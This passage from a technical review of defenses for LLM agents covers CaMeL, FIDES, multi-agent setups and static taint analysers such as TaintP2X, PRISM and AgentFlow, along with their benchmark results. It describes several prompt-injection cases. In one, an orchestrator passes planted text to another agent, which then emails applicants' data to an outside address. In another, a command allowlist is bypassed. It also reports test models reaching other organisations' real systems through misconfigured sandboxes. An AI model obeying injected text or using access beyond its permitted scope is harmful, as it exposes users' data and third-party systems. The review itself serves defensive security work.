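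CaMeL offers two guarantees. Peters-Gill and colleagues define the first, *control-flow integrity*, as keeping the agent's tool calls within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted data can influence which branch of the plan the program takes, but it can't add a branch. The second guarantee is that every tool call complies with the system's policies, so it applies only if someone has written policies.

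Both guarantees assume that the user's request and the developers' prompts are trustworthy, and that the interpreter tracks data correctly. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adds the condition that the quarantined model must not control part of the plan. Garby and colleagues saw this condition fail when they tested CaMeL without policies on an AgentDojo banking task in which the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two trials, the privileged model wrote a loop that could carry out an instruction for each tool. The file's contents then determined which tools the agent used, and the agent stayed within its plan because the plan allowed almost any action.

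Garby and colleagues also found gaps in the interpreter's tracking. If a branch depends on a secret and changes a public variable, CaMeL marks the variable as secret. But if the program skips that branch, the variable stays tagged as public, even though its unchanged value now reveals something about the secret. Peters-Gill and colleagues confirm that their extension of CaMeL inherits this flaw. CaMeL has no mathematical proof that would rule out such gaps, and its developers have called formalization a "crucial direction" for further work.

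#### What CaMeL stopped, and at what price

Peters-Gill and colleagues split AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents and attacked the resulting system, using five models and no data policies. On average, 12.9 percent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, compared with 0.2 percent when each agent ran it. Most of the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 (36.1 percent to 0.5) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (24.6 to 0.4). Even without CaMeL, only 1.5 percent of attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5, and none succeeded against GPT-5.5.

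The GPT-5.5 result is a poor reason to skip CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that attackers who adapted their methods in a large public competition had some success against every leading model they tried. A score of zero on fixed attacks is evidence about how often attacks succeed, whereas CaMeL's first guarantee doesn't depend on how persuasive the email is.

That guarantee also covers less than the low attack rates suggest. Garby and colleagues sorted the 144 combinations of task and attack in AgentDojo's banking section. In 97 of them, the attacker needs a tool call that wouldn't appear in any sensible plan for the user's task, so fixing the plan in advance is usually enough to stop the attack. In the other 47, the plan already contains what the attacker needs, such as a payment in a payment task, so the defense depends mainly on the data policies.

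Those policies reduce the number of ordinary tasks CaMeL completes. When Garby and colleagues reran it on the banking tasks with policies on, it blocked every attack in the completed runs but finished only 18 of 48 ordinary runs, about half its rate without them. Even without policies, CaMeL lowers task completion. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks from another benchmark, AssetOpsBench, Peters-Gill and colleagues measured an average drop of 21.6 percentage points, and a drop of 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most of the failures they examined happened because the agent had committed to a plan before seeing the data and couldn't add a step when it needed one.

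One kind of attack remains possible even with a correct interpreter, because tracking where text came from doesn't show whether it is true. The user asks the agent to pay whatever a file says, and the attacker replaces the file with a false bill. According to Garby and colleagues, CaMeL's developers recorded a successful attack of this kind and placed it outside their threat model. Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, runs on an interpreter with machine-checked security proofs, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs, both through a false payment request in a file.

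The false amount in the office assistant's threat model poses the same problem. The supplier controls the amount if the plan copies it from the email, but can at most affect which invoice the assistant looks up if the plan gets the amount from the database. A reviewer can tell which source the assistant uses by reading the plan.

#### Several agents, and plans checked in advance

CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when agents work together, even if each of them runs CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with one agent that queried a database of job applicants, another that sent messages, and an orchestrator that passed work between them. The user asked for a summary to go to a colleague on Slack. The researchers had planted text in the database, but it didn't change the plans of the database agent or the orchestrator. However, the orchestrator put the summary into its request to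 the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction and also emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

Every attack that got past CaMeL in the larger test worked this way. Peters-Gill and colleagues' fix, multi-CaMeL, has separate channels for instructions and data, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. With it, none of the attacks succeeded against any of the five models, but task completion on AssetOpsBench fell by another 3.2 points on average.

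CaMeLoT, Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of CaMeL, checks the plan before any tool runs. It maps the plan's possible sequences of steps, and a *model checker* searches them for one that breaks a rule, for example by sending a direct message to an untrusted recipient. If the checker finds one, the privileged model receives it as feedback and tries to repair the plan. CaMeLoT overestimates what loops can do, so it may reject some safe plans. CaMeL's own checks must still handle facts that exist only at runtime, such as who may read a particular invoice.

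### FIDES: labels on everything the agent reads

FIDES, from Microsoft, lets the model choose one step at a time, as ordinary agents do, but restricts each choice according to what the model has already seen. The system, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), attaches two labels to each piece of data. The integrity label is either "trusted" or "untrusted", and the confidentiality label can list who may read the data.

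Combined data keeps the restrictions of every source. A summary of a trusted and an untrusted document is untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one document and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both.

In the supplier's invoice example, the conversation starts as trusted because it contains only the employee's request. The inbox tool returns an untrusted email, so FIDES hides the text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or have a quarantined model extract something from it. It can also open the variable, but then the whole conversation becomes untrusted.

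FIDES checks the labels before each tool call. One policy allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision to take it and any argument that matters came from trusted data. Another allows information to go only to people who are permitted to read it. The labels need to be as detailed as the permissions the company intends. If every balance is marked "staff only", the second policy will block the reply the employee asked for.

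Costa and colleagues also describe a deliberate exception. The quarantined model can answer a question with only "yes" or "no", such as whether an email contains a meeting request, and a policy may let the planning model act on the answer. An attacker then controls a single bit, which is too little to carry an instruction but could still do damage if the question is whether goods have arrived and the next step is a payment.

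#### What FIDES guarantees

The confidentiality guarantee, called *explicit secrecy*, requires that the same steps leave the same public results whatever the secrets are. Let *g* be the combined effect on the stored data of any series of steps that the agent carried out. If two possible starting states, *d*₁ and *d*₂, differ only in their secrets, an outsider can't tell them apart. Explicit secrecy requires that the outsider can't tell *g*(*d*₁) from *g*(*d*₂) either.

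The definition holds the steps fixed, so it doesn't cover what an outsider can learn from the agent's choice of steps. If the assistant sends reminders only to customers who owe more than $10,000, anyone who gets a reminder learns something about their balance, even if the message contains no figures. The definition also doesn't cover clues from timing and message length. Costa and colleagues chose this weaker property because a stronger one would rule out most tool calls that an outsider could observe after the agent had read a secret.

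The formal argument assumes that the model is deterministic and that the user's messages, the developers' prompts and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. It also requires correct labels. In their AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues inferred an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, and they acknowledge that the real audience may have been wider.

#### What FIDES achieved on AgentDojo

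With GPT-4o and one fixed style of attack, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent without policy checks, 21 against FIDES without the checks, and none against FIDES with them. These counts exclude cases that Costa and colleagues judged harmless or wrongly scored; under AgentDojo's own scoring, three attacks succeeded against FIDES with its checks on. Some of the excluded cases were actions that the policies allowed, such as sending a Slack message without a link, so "none" means that no attack broke the policies.

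The basic agent with policy checks also had no successful injections, so the checks alone account for that result. The hidden variables mainly help the agent complete more tasks under those checks, as the completion rates without attacks show.

| Tasks | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, checks | FIDES, no checks | FIDES, checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 63.5% | 59.0% |
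| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 50.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 65.0% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 63.8% | 47.6% |

Travel is the exception because the policies allow many travel tools to act on untrusted data as long as nothing confidential leaks. Many of the banking failures were intentional because FIDES blocks payments based on an untrusted file, even when the user asks the agent to follow that file. Other failures were GPT-4o's mistakes with variables. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, used variables better. Both models date from 2024. Peters-Gill and colleagues found smaller losses for CaMeL with newer models, which suggests that FIDES would also cause smaller losses today.

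Kolluri and colleagues, some of whom also worked on FIDES, argue that tables like this one make the defenses look worse than they are. In practice, an agent without labels would have to ask a person before every consequential action. With OpenAI's o3-mini, such an agent needed about 48 approvals for the AgentDojo tasks it completed, while FIDES needed about 19 with a similar completion rate. When nobody was available to approve actions, the agent without labels completed 24.3 percent of tasks and FIDES completed 50.1 percent. Prudentia, a version of FIDES that tells the planning model about the labels and policies, reached 59.1 percent.

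This is a good argument for labels, but it doesn't show how reliable human approval is. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would stop every harmful action. They counted the interruptions but didn't test how carefully employees read approval requests when they are tired and have already seen many.

With FIDES too, an attacker can still put false content in a permitted field. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks the agent to send a summary of three emails, one of which tells the quarantined model to write an empty summary. The agent then sends an empty message to the right person. A stricter policy could require the content to be trusted as well, but then the agent couldn't send a summary of any outside email.

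### Is prompt injection like SQL injection?

In an SQL injection, text entered in a form becomes part of a database command. Developers prevent this with parameterized queries, in which they write the command in advance and leave a blank for the text, which the database engine treats only as data. David C argues that LLMs may never have an equivalent fix, because a model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text before it, without separating instructions from data. The article calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that an attacker may always find a way to manipulate into misusing its privileges.

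CaMeL's plan resembles a parameterized query. The privileged model writes the tool calls in advance, and the email can only supply values for them. If the interpreter works correctly, the email can't add a tool call, just as a form entry can't add a database command. Even if David C is right that the model will always be confusable, a reviewer can still make a "never" claim about the program around it. The article recommends safeguards of this kind and cites CaMeL as an early example.

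The comparison is weaker for what fills the blanks. A false form entry in a database doesn't change the entries next to it, but when a quarantined model reads three emails together, one hostile email can spoil the summary of the other two. Blanks also don't work for tasks in which the user wants the agent to treat a document as instructions. Costa and colleagues found that the right steps depend on the content of the data in about 44 percent of AgentDojo's banking tasks, compared with 5 percent of workspace tasks. David C seems right that an LLM may be the wrong tool for the riskiest of these tasks if the system can't tolerate the remaining risk.

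### When the isolation isn't there

These designs also depend on facts about each installation that no published proof or benchmark can establish. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes four incidents in which one such assumption failed during cybersecurity tests in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open, and the models gained access to other organizations' real systems. The same outside partner had built all the tests, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) places the misconfiguration in a third party's test environment.

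Anthropic believes that the incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The sentence in the prompt described the isolation but didn't enforce it, and a note on an architecture diagram wouldn't enforce it either.

Anthropic also misjudged which tests the problem affected. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts from runs in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, but it missed a set of runs that also had access. One of them, from January 2026, contained the fourth incident, which Anthropic found only after identifying the missing transcripts in August.

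### Comparing the diagram with the running system

To avoid this, a reviewer can take each assumption on the diagram and look for evidence of it in the system as it runs.

| What the diagram shows | What to check in the running system | Why it might be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The sandbox has no internet access | Connection attempts from inside the sandbox, and the network rules in force | Anthropic's test environments had access that nobody intended |
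| The query tool can only read | The permissions that the database reports for the account in use | An administrator may have expanded them since the review |
| Every tool call passes through the policy check | Calls in the tools' own logs that have no matching entry in the policy log | Palumbo and colleagues' guarantees hold only if the monitor intercepts every action |
| Data policies are on | The policies loaded at startup, and a harmless test call that one of them should refuse | CaMeL also runs without policies, as Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests did |
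| The planning model never sees untrusted text | The prompts it actually receives, including requests from other agents | Peters-Gill and colleagues' orchestrator passed on untrusted text as an instruction |
| Labels show who may read the data | The sharing settings of a sample of documents | Costa and colleagues had to infer the readers of an email |

The check on the query tool shows why the source of evidence matters. A configuration file may name a read-only account while the running program uses another that somebody set up during an emergency. The database can show which account has logged in and what that account may do.

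Searching logs can reveal a false assumption after the fact. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

It takes much less effort to try a connection from inside the sandbox before the agent starts. A failed attempt is limited evidence, because it covers only one destination at one moment. The sandbox might block a test address but allow a software repository that the agent needs to install packages. The reviewer therefore also needs the full list of permitted destinations and has to consider what an attacker could do with each one.

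## Static analysis of data that passes through a model

After the architecture review, the reviewer checks the code to see whether an attacker's text could still reach a dangerous operation. An application may have too much code to read line by line, so reviewers rely mostly on a static analyzer, a program that examines code without running it. Static analyzers have long been good at finding SQL injection and similar flaws by following data from one line to the next, but they lose track of the data at a model call.

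### Function summaries, and the one that is missing

Taint analysis begins at a source, such as the line in the office assistant that fetches an email, and marks the result as tainted. If the next line joins the email to other text, the joined text is tainted too. When tainted data goes into a function, the analyzer has to determine whether the function's result should also be marked as tainted.

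A static analyzer tracks tainted data through a function call using a *summary*, a short description of how the function's inputs affect its output. For example, a function that trims spaces returns tainted text if it receives tainted text, while a function that returns today's date always gives a clean result. The analyzer can generate many summaries by analyzing each function's code once. People can also write summaries for libraries by hand, and GitHub's *CodeQL 2.26.1* (2026) describes a format in which users of the CodeQL analyzer store such summaries as data.

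A model call has no summary of this kind. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) represents the call as *o* = *M*(*T*[*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ]), where *T* is the prompt template, each *p* is a *placeholder* (a slot that the program fills at runtime), *M* is the model and *o* is its reply. In the office assistant, one placeholder holds the employee's request, another holds the supplier's email, and the reply might be a database query. The code doesn't show whether any of the email ends up in the query.

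How much of the input reaches the model's output depends on the prompt template. If the template is for translating an email, nearly everything in the email reaches the reply. If it is for checking whether the email is about an invoice, the reply contains only "yes" or "no". A single data-flow summary for all model calls would be wrong for one of these templates.

An analyzer without a summary has to assume whether the model's reply is clean or tainted. If it treats the reply as clean, it misses every path that runs through the model. This would include the LangChain flaw in which a component for arithmetic ran code that the model had written, because the attacker's text reached the dangerous function only through the reply. If the analyzer treats every reply as tainted, it keeps those paths but also raises alarms about replies that no attacker can influence or that later code makes safe.

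Treating every model reply as tainted has one advantage. If the analyzer still finds no path from a reply to a function that runs code, the reviewer has evidence that replies never reach such a function, whatever the model outputs. This conclusion assumes that the analyzer knows all the dangerous functions and can follow all of the program's code.

### What CodeQL and Semgrep check today

CodeQL, the analyzer behind GitHub's code scanning service, now checks some of the data that goes into a model. GitHub's July 2026 announcement of CodeQL 2.26.0 describes a new query for JavaScript and TypeScript that reports untrusted values flowing into a *system prompt*, the part of a prompt that contains the developers' standing instructions. According to its documentation, GitHub's *System prompt injection*, the query is in the default set of checks, is rated as high-precision and also covers the descriptions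 of an agent's tools.

In this query, the prompt is the sink, so the analysis stops at the model call. *CodeQL 2.26.0* (GitHub, 2026) adds more prompts as sinks, for the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google libraries, but its full list of changes doesn't add the model's reply as a source. GitHub noted an experimental Python query for prompt injection in an earlier release. The main security changes GitHub (2026) announced in September for version 2.26.4 concern GitHub Actions, its automation service. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a standard CodeQL scan would report a path from a model's reply to a database.

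The new query wouldn't flag the supplier's email either, because the email reaches the model as the result of a tool call and never enters the system prompt. BazookaMusic (2026), a contributor to CodeQL, drafted a companion query for untrusted text in ordinary user messages, but rated its precision as low and left it out of the standard sets. That's sensible, since user messages are supposed to contain what users write, and a query that reports all of them would flag nearly every chatbot.

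When the system prompt query raises an alert, GitHub recommends moving the untrusted value into a user message, so that the model "treats it as user content". This removes the alert and probably makes an attack harder, but a model can still follow instructions in a user message. If the program sends the model's reply to a database, the database is still exposed.

Semgrep, another widely used analyzer, leaves more to the people who write its rules. According to Semgrep, each rule in its taint mode defines its own sources and sinks as patterns for the analyzer to match. A team could write a rule with the model call as the source and the database call as the sink. Xu and colleagues say that CodeQL and Semgrep never mark a model's reply as a source, but this can't be a limit of Semgrep's engine, because rule writers choose the sources.

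At least one commercial scanner now checks for unsanitized model output in dangerous places. AWS's *April 2026 change log* (2026) describes a Python rule that does this for more than ten model providers and over 35 sink patterns, including functions that run code, query databases and load stored objects.

A clean scan therefore means little until the reviewer knows which rules ran and for which language. The AWS rule doesn't apply if the office assistant is written in TypeScript, and CodeQL's new system prompt query doesn't apply if it is written in Python.

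### TaintP2X: starting from the reply

*TaintP2X*, which He, Wang and colleagues presented at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2026, describes a tool that looks for paths from a model's reply to a dangerous operation. The paper calls these flaws "prompt-to-anything injection" because the reply might end up as a command, a query, a file path or a web address.

TaintP2X first identifies where a program receives a model's reply. It looks for calls to 97 functions, 49 from model providers' own libraries and 48 from libraries such as LangChain that sit between a program and a provider. Developers often wrap these in functions of their own, so the office assistant's code might call `ask_assistant` everywhere and the provider's library only once. TaintP2X finds that one call, extracts the code around it and uses a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge whether the wrapper returns a model's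 reply. If so, TaintP2X treats the wrapper as a source too.

TaintP2X then traces the model's replies with an analysis that He and colleagues built on Pysa, an open-source analyzer for Python. Within each function, it connects the line that sets a variable to the lines that use it. Across functions, it works forward from the replies and backward from 236 sinks, which include functions that run code, open files, query databases and make network requests. It keeps the functions it reaches from both directions and checks whether an unbroken path connects a reply to a sink.

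Finally, TaintP2X uses the language model to discard false alarms. The model checks whether an outsider can influence the prompt, and TaintP2X drops the path if the developers wrote the whole prompt in advance. The model also looks for code along the path that makes the reply safe. It examines the path one function at a time, and can search the rest of the program for context, because function names can be misleading. For example, a function called `validate_sql_query` may only search for two suspicious phrases.

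In the office assistant, TaintP2X should report the path from the reply to the query tool if it can follow the code that connects them. The email influences the prompt, and nothing in the Python code checks the query. The database enforces the read-only account's permissions, and TaintP2X doesn't analyze the database. The finding would still be useful because it shows the reviewer that only those permissions protect the data from the email.

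#### The run on 4,772 repositories

He and colleagues collected 41,266 GitHub repositories that contained both a model client and a dangerous function, and kept the 4,772 with at least 50 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. They then ran the tool with different parts switched on.

| Parts in use | Reported | Real | False alarms | Real flaws dropped, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing from listed functions | 218 | 79 | 139 | Not given |
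| With wrappers added as sources | 263 | 95 | 168 | Not given |
| With the check for safe handling | 132 | 85 | 47 | 0 |
| With the check on who controls the prompt | 114 | 78 | 36 | 4 |

Basic tracing, which treats every reply as tainted, had a precision of 36.2 percent (79 real flaws in 218 reports). The complete tool reached 68.4 percent (78 of 114). It found one fewer real flaw but raised about a quarter as many false alarms, so a reviewer would have roughly half as many reports to read.

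The count of dropped flaws is harder to accept. The last three rows all start from the same 263 candidates, so the number of real flaws among them should stay the same. But it falls from 95 before any pruning to 82 in the last row, where the tool reported 78 and dropped 4. The number of candidates counted as harmless rises by 13 over the same rows, from 168 to 181, which accounts for the difference.

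He and colleagues may have changed their minds about the 13, for example because the language model's output revealed a safeguard they had overlooked. If so, the original count of 95 was too high, and pruning kept 78 of 82 real flaws, or 95 percent. If instead the count of 95 was right, pruning removed 17 real flaws and kept only 82 percent.

He and colleagues attribute the four dropped flaws mainly to the check on who controls the prompt, but they don't explain the 13. Adding the check for safe handling lowers the number of real flaws by ten both with and without the wrappers, yet the table reports none dropped in either case. This suggests that what the researchers counted as a real flaw changed with the tool's verdicts, so it's safer to treat four as a minimum.

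Both percentages also leave out flaws that the tracing missed. TaintP2X found 27 of 35 known flaws in a separate test, which gives a better idea of how many it misses. He et al. note that the tool struggles with code that loads modules or generates other code while running, which is common in LLM-integrated applications.

Most of the remaining false alarms came from functions that only looked like model calls, sinks that were harmless in the way the program used them, and runtime checks that blocked the dangerous input but that the analysis didn't take into account.

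#### What the maintainers said

He and colleagues report 101 paths in 75 projects. Of these paths, 74 lead to functions that run code or commands. They sent 40 issues to the projects' maintainers, who confirmed 7 and had fixed 5 of them by the time of publication. They don't say how many of the other 33 the maintainers rejected and how many got no answer, so those issues were not necessarily false alarms.

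Still, 7 out of 40 is low for findings that the researchers had selected as high-confidence. Part of the reason may be that a real path isn't always a flaw that needs fixing. The findings that He and colleagues didn't submit included paths in test and demonstration code, and paths that could expose only unimportant local files. A desktop program that runs whatever code its owner asks for also has a path from the model's reply to a dangerous function, but an attacker gains nothing from it unless text from someone other than the owner can get into the prompt.

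### PRISM: which inputs get through the model

TaintP2X treats the reply as a whole. PRISM, developed by Xu and colleagues, analyzes which placeholders in a prompt affect the reply. If the supplier's email were found to have no effect, the analyzer could ignore it when determining whether the reply is tainted.

Xu and colleagues classify the effect into five levels by how much of a placeholder's content survives. The examples here are for the office assistant.

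| Level | What survives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L4, lexical preservation | The exact words | The reply repeats the supplier's invoice number |
| L3, semantic preservation | The meaning, in other words | The reply rephrases the supplier's complaint |
| L2, compressed | The main points | The reply sums up a long email in two sentences |
| L1, signal extraction | A single judgment or number | The reply rates the email as urgent |
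| L0, blocked or absent | Nothing visible | The reply shows no trace of the company's slogan |

They also distinguish three forms of output: natural language, structured formats such as JSON or tables, and executable output such as code, SQL and shell commands. The form matters because an attacker's command does nothing in a paragraph meant for a person to read but could do a lot of damage in a tool call.

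PRISM's 25 labels come from these two dimensions, though they don't correspond exactly to combinations of the two. Two of the researchers drafted 15 labels from the theory, then added ten after reviewing 200 real examples. Some labels describe what the model did with the text, such as "Translation" or "Binary Decision", and others describe what it produced, such as "Code Snippet". About three quarters of placeholders have several labels.

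To get the examples, Xu and colleagues used an agent that read open-source Python programs and located their model calls. The agent made up a plausible value for each placeholder, filled in the prompt and sent it to a model. This produced 8,119 pairs of a placeholder and a reply. Three language models from different companies labeled each pair separately, then received one another's labels and reasons and could revise their own. PRISM keeps a label if at least two of the three models chose it.

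#### From labels to a taint summary

Four of the labels mean that the content didn't get through: "Ignored", "Missing Context" (the model lacked information it needed), "Missing Capabilities" (it lacked a tool or ability) and "Policy Refusal". Call this set *N*, and let *L*(*p*) be the labels of placeholder *p*. A placeholder counts as *reachable* if at least one of its labels is outside *N*:

reach(*p*) ⇔ *L*(*p*) ⊈ *N*

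The reply is then tainted if at least one placeholder is both reachable and tainted. Suppose the email gets the labels "Keyword Echo" and "Code Snippet" because the assistant copied an invoice number from it into a query. Both labels are outside *N* and the email is untrusted, so the reply is tainted. If "Ignored" were the email's only label, the analyzer would treat the reply as clean, as long as the rest of the prompt was trusted.

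Taint analysis turns the 25 labels into a yes or no. It treats an email that the model quotes in full the same as one it reduces to "urgent". This caution is justified because a single word can be enough to trigger a payment.

The finer distinctions are more useful for deciding what to read first. In the cases Xu and colleagues checked by hand, the placeholder's content could reach a dangerous function in 52 of the 61 labeled "Code Snippet", but in none of the 11 labeled "General Summarization".

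#### The taint analysis test

To test PRISM, Xu and colleagues took 62 Python files that contained dangerous functions and paired each placeholder with each sink in the same file, which gave 353 pairs. Three reviewers judged whether an attacker who fully controlled the placeholder could get content through the model to that sink, and a majority said yes for 110 pairs.

The main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*) and is low if either is low.

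| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "yes" to every pair | 31.2% | 100% | 47.5% |
| Ask GPT-5.5 the whole question | 69.4% | 39.1% | 50.0% |
| Ask DeepSeek-v4 the whole question | 58.1% | 68.2% | 62.8% |
| PRISM with GPT-5.5 | 72.5% | 93.6% | 81.7% |

DeepSeek-v4 was the best of four models that answered the whole question in one step. PRISM scored between 78.6 and 81.7 percent with the same four models, so its lead doesn't depend on one of them. (The separate discussion of errors counts 17 misses and 17 false alarms, which doesn't match any of these four runs. The GPT-5.5 figures work out to about 7 misses and 39 false alarms.)

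PRISM's lead is real, but the labels can't account for most of it. PRISM answers "no" if all of a placeholder's labels are in *N*. Otherwise it passes the pair to a second step, in which a language model receives only the source code and the location of the sink, and decides whether the reply can reach it. The labels can only remove findings, so the rise in GPT-5.5's recall from 39.1 to 93.6 percent must come from the second step, where the model has an easier question to answer.

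The labels can't have removed many false alarms either. Only 30 of the 353 pairs had the label "Ignored". The published breakdown leaves out labels with fewer than five occurrences, and the other three labels in *N* don't appear in it, so together they cover at most 12 more pairs. With GPT-5.5, PRISM correctly dismissed about 204 pairs, so the second step must have dismissed at least 160 of them.

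A fairer baseline would have treated every reply as tainted and then used the same second step to trace it through the code. The baseline with an F1 of 47.5 percent does no tracing, so it outputs "yes" even where the reply never reaches the sink, and it scores worse than a reasonable cautious analyzer would.

In Xu and colleagues' larger dataset, the placeholder had some effect on the reply in 93 percent of the 8,119 pairs, which also suggests that the cautious assumption is usually right at the model call itself. When they used the labels to find code that has no influence on a model's reply, only 32 of 295 files contained a placeholder that the model had completely ignored or blocked. Most false alarms seem to arise after the reply, when the analyzer has to work out what the program does with it.

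#### Six flaws in OpenClaw

Xu and colleagues also tried PRISM on OpenClaw, an open-source personal AI assistant written in TypeScript. They tried to reproduce each of its closed reports of prompt injection with two 2025 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Six attacks still worked, and Xu and colleagues attribute the failure of the others to the models' safety training.

They describe all six flaws as CVEs but give numbers for only two. CVE-2026-27001 involves injection through the path of the assistant's working folder. CVE-2026-22175 lets an attacker bypass OpenClaw's list of approved commands. The attacker's message enters the prompt, the model turns it into a tool call, and OpenClaw runs the command.

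Xu and colleagues compared the code before and after the fix for each flaw, which made 12 cases. PRISM classified all 12 correctly. A language model that answered the whole question in one step missed two flaws and raised a false alarm about one fix. Before the fixes, all six placeholders had the label "Content Expansion", meaning the model generated new content from them. Afterward, five had the label "Ignored" and one had "Policy Refusal".

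This is encouraging, particularly as PRISM's labels came from Python programs, but 12 cases is very few. The labels also describe what a model did with a particular message, and the model might respond differently next time. The refusal is the least convincing, because it belongs to the fix for the list of approved commands. Software normally checks commands against such a list after the model has replied. If the fix repaired the list, the best evidence for it is in the code that checks commands, and whether the model refuses shouldn't matter.

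OpenClaw is an agent, but Xu and colleagues tested PRISM only on individual model calls. In the office assistant, the email enters the second prompt, the reply to that prompt produces a query, and the query's result enters the third prompt. Xu and colleagues suggest labeling each call in turn, but leave this to future work. A wrong label on any call could then cause the analysis to miss the whole path.

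### When an attacker chooses the input

The main reason to doubt PRISM's labels in a security review is that they come from ordinary inputs. The agent filled in the placeholders with values that the programs would plausibly receive, such as a polite question about an invoice. If the model ignored that question, PRISM labels the placeholder "Ignored", even though an attacker would write text that the model is much less likely to ignore.

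The other labels in *N* have the same weakness. If a model couldn't use a value because it lacked some information, an attacker may be able to supply that information. If the model refused a request, the attacker can try a different one.

PRISM's rule makes this more serious. A placeholder with trusted content can't taint the reply, whatever its labels, so the labels change the result only for placeholders with untrusted content, whose values an attacker may choose.

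Xu and colleagues recognize part of the problem. They call their method sound only relative to its labels, meaning that it loses no path as long as the labels never wrongly mark a placeholder as blocked. They argue that the template's wording determines how a placeholder affects the reply, and that the model makes little difference. As evidence, they cite the agreement among the three labeling models, which was 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With two human labelers included, agreement was 0.72 on a smaller sample.

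But all the labelers saw the same value and reply. Their agreement shows that people and models describe what happened in similar ways, but it doesn't show what would happen with a different value. Xu and colleagues also estimate only a 0.09 percent chance that the next file would need a new label. That is good evidence that 25 labels are enough, but not that "Ignored" is the right label for a hostile email.

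The test on 353 pairs comes closer, because the reviewers had to imagine an attacker who fully controls the placeholder. They decided that the attacker's content could reach the sink in 4 of the 30 pairs labeled "Ignored". PRISM didn't necessarily miss all four, because some may have had another label that kept them reachable. Xu and colleagues do say that a few of PRISM's misses came from wrong labels, including a system prompt labeled "Ignored" that affected the style of the reply.

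However, the reviewers reached their verdicts by reading the code and the model's reply to an ordinary value. Nobody put hostile text into the 30 placeholders to see whether the model would still ignore it. Only the six OpenClaw cases involved working attacks. Xu and colleagues therefore leave the objection unanswered, although they acknowledge that a wrong label can hide a flaw. They could test it by filling the blocked placeholders with known injection attempts and counting how many labels change.

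Until someone does, a reviewer can use the labels to decide which paths to read first, but shouldn't rely on them to rule out a placeholder that an outsider can write to. The reviewer loses little this way, because only 7 percent of the placeholders in the dataset were fully blocked. In the office assistant, the reviewer would still treat the supplier's email as tainted even if the model had ignored every email in the sample runs.

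## Static analysis of tools, permissions and guards

If an attacker's email can influence the model's reply, the reviewer needs to know what a reply can make the program do. In an agent, this depends mostly on its tools. A *capability inventory* lists them, along with the arguments the model can set, the permissions each tool has and the guards that restrict it. A reviewer can get much of this from the source code before the agent runs. For the office assistant, the inventory might look like this:

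| Tool | What the model can set | Permission | Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the inbox | Search terms | Reads all of the company's email | None |
| Query the accounts | The whole SQL query | Whatever the database account allows | None in the program's code |
| Send a message | Recipient, subject and text | Sends from the company's address | The contact list, which covers only the recipient |

Even this short list shows that nothing checks the contents of outgoing messages. Permissions are the hardest part to get from code, because they are often in other systems, such as the accounts database.

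### How frameworks hide the links

Ordinary analyzers work out which functions call which, but developers often build agents on a framework that makes many of the important calls. In Python, a developer can turn a function into a tool by putting a *decorator*, a marker such as `@tool`, on the line above it. The framework then describes the function to the model and calls it whenever the model's reply includes a request for it. The developer's own code may never call the function, so an analyzer that has no rule for the decorator can't connect the function to the model.

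Some links between tools are defined in settings rather than function calls. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a research agent searches the web and an operations agent sends email through a remote MCP server. The research agent can hand work to the operations agent, the two share a memory, and every email needs approval. A hostile web page could therefore influence an email, even though the program contains no function call from the search tool to the email tool. The developer sets up the handoff, the shared memory and the approval step by passing values to the framework.

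Wang and colleagues' analyzer, also called AgentFlow, has rules for 143 such features in five Python frameworks. It finds each feature in the code, traces the names back to their definitions, and builds a graph of the agents, prompts, models, tools, memory and approval rules. On a sample of 60 projects, the median graph had 17 nodes and 28 links. Agent-Wiz, an existing tool that mainly parses the code's syntax, produced a median of 4 nodes and no links. Wang and colleagues don't report how many of AgentFlow's links are correct.

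AgentFlow searched 5,399 open-source agent programs for paths from a prompt to a tool with serious effects, such as sending data out or running commands, and flagged 238 programs. Two of the researchers read the code behind 100 of the reports and judged 73 to be real. In 25 of the 27 false alarms, AgentFlow had traced the path correctly, but the researchers considered the tool harmless.

Whether they were right depends on the application. Twenty of those 25 tools read local files or ran read-only database queries. The office assistant's query tool is also read-only, but it can expose a customer's balance. A reviewer who counts reading as dangerous would put the precision at 93 percent.

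The researchers also examined 100 agents that had powerful tools but no warning from AgentFlow, and found nine risks it had missed. This isn't enough to calculate AgentFlow's recall, because they don't say how many such agents there were in total. If there were 5,000, for example, AgentFlow would have missed about 450 risks.

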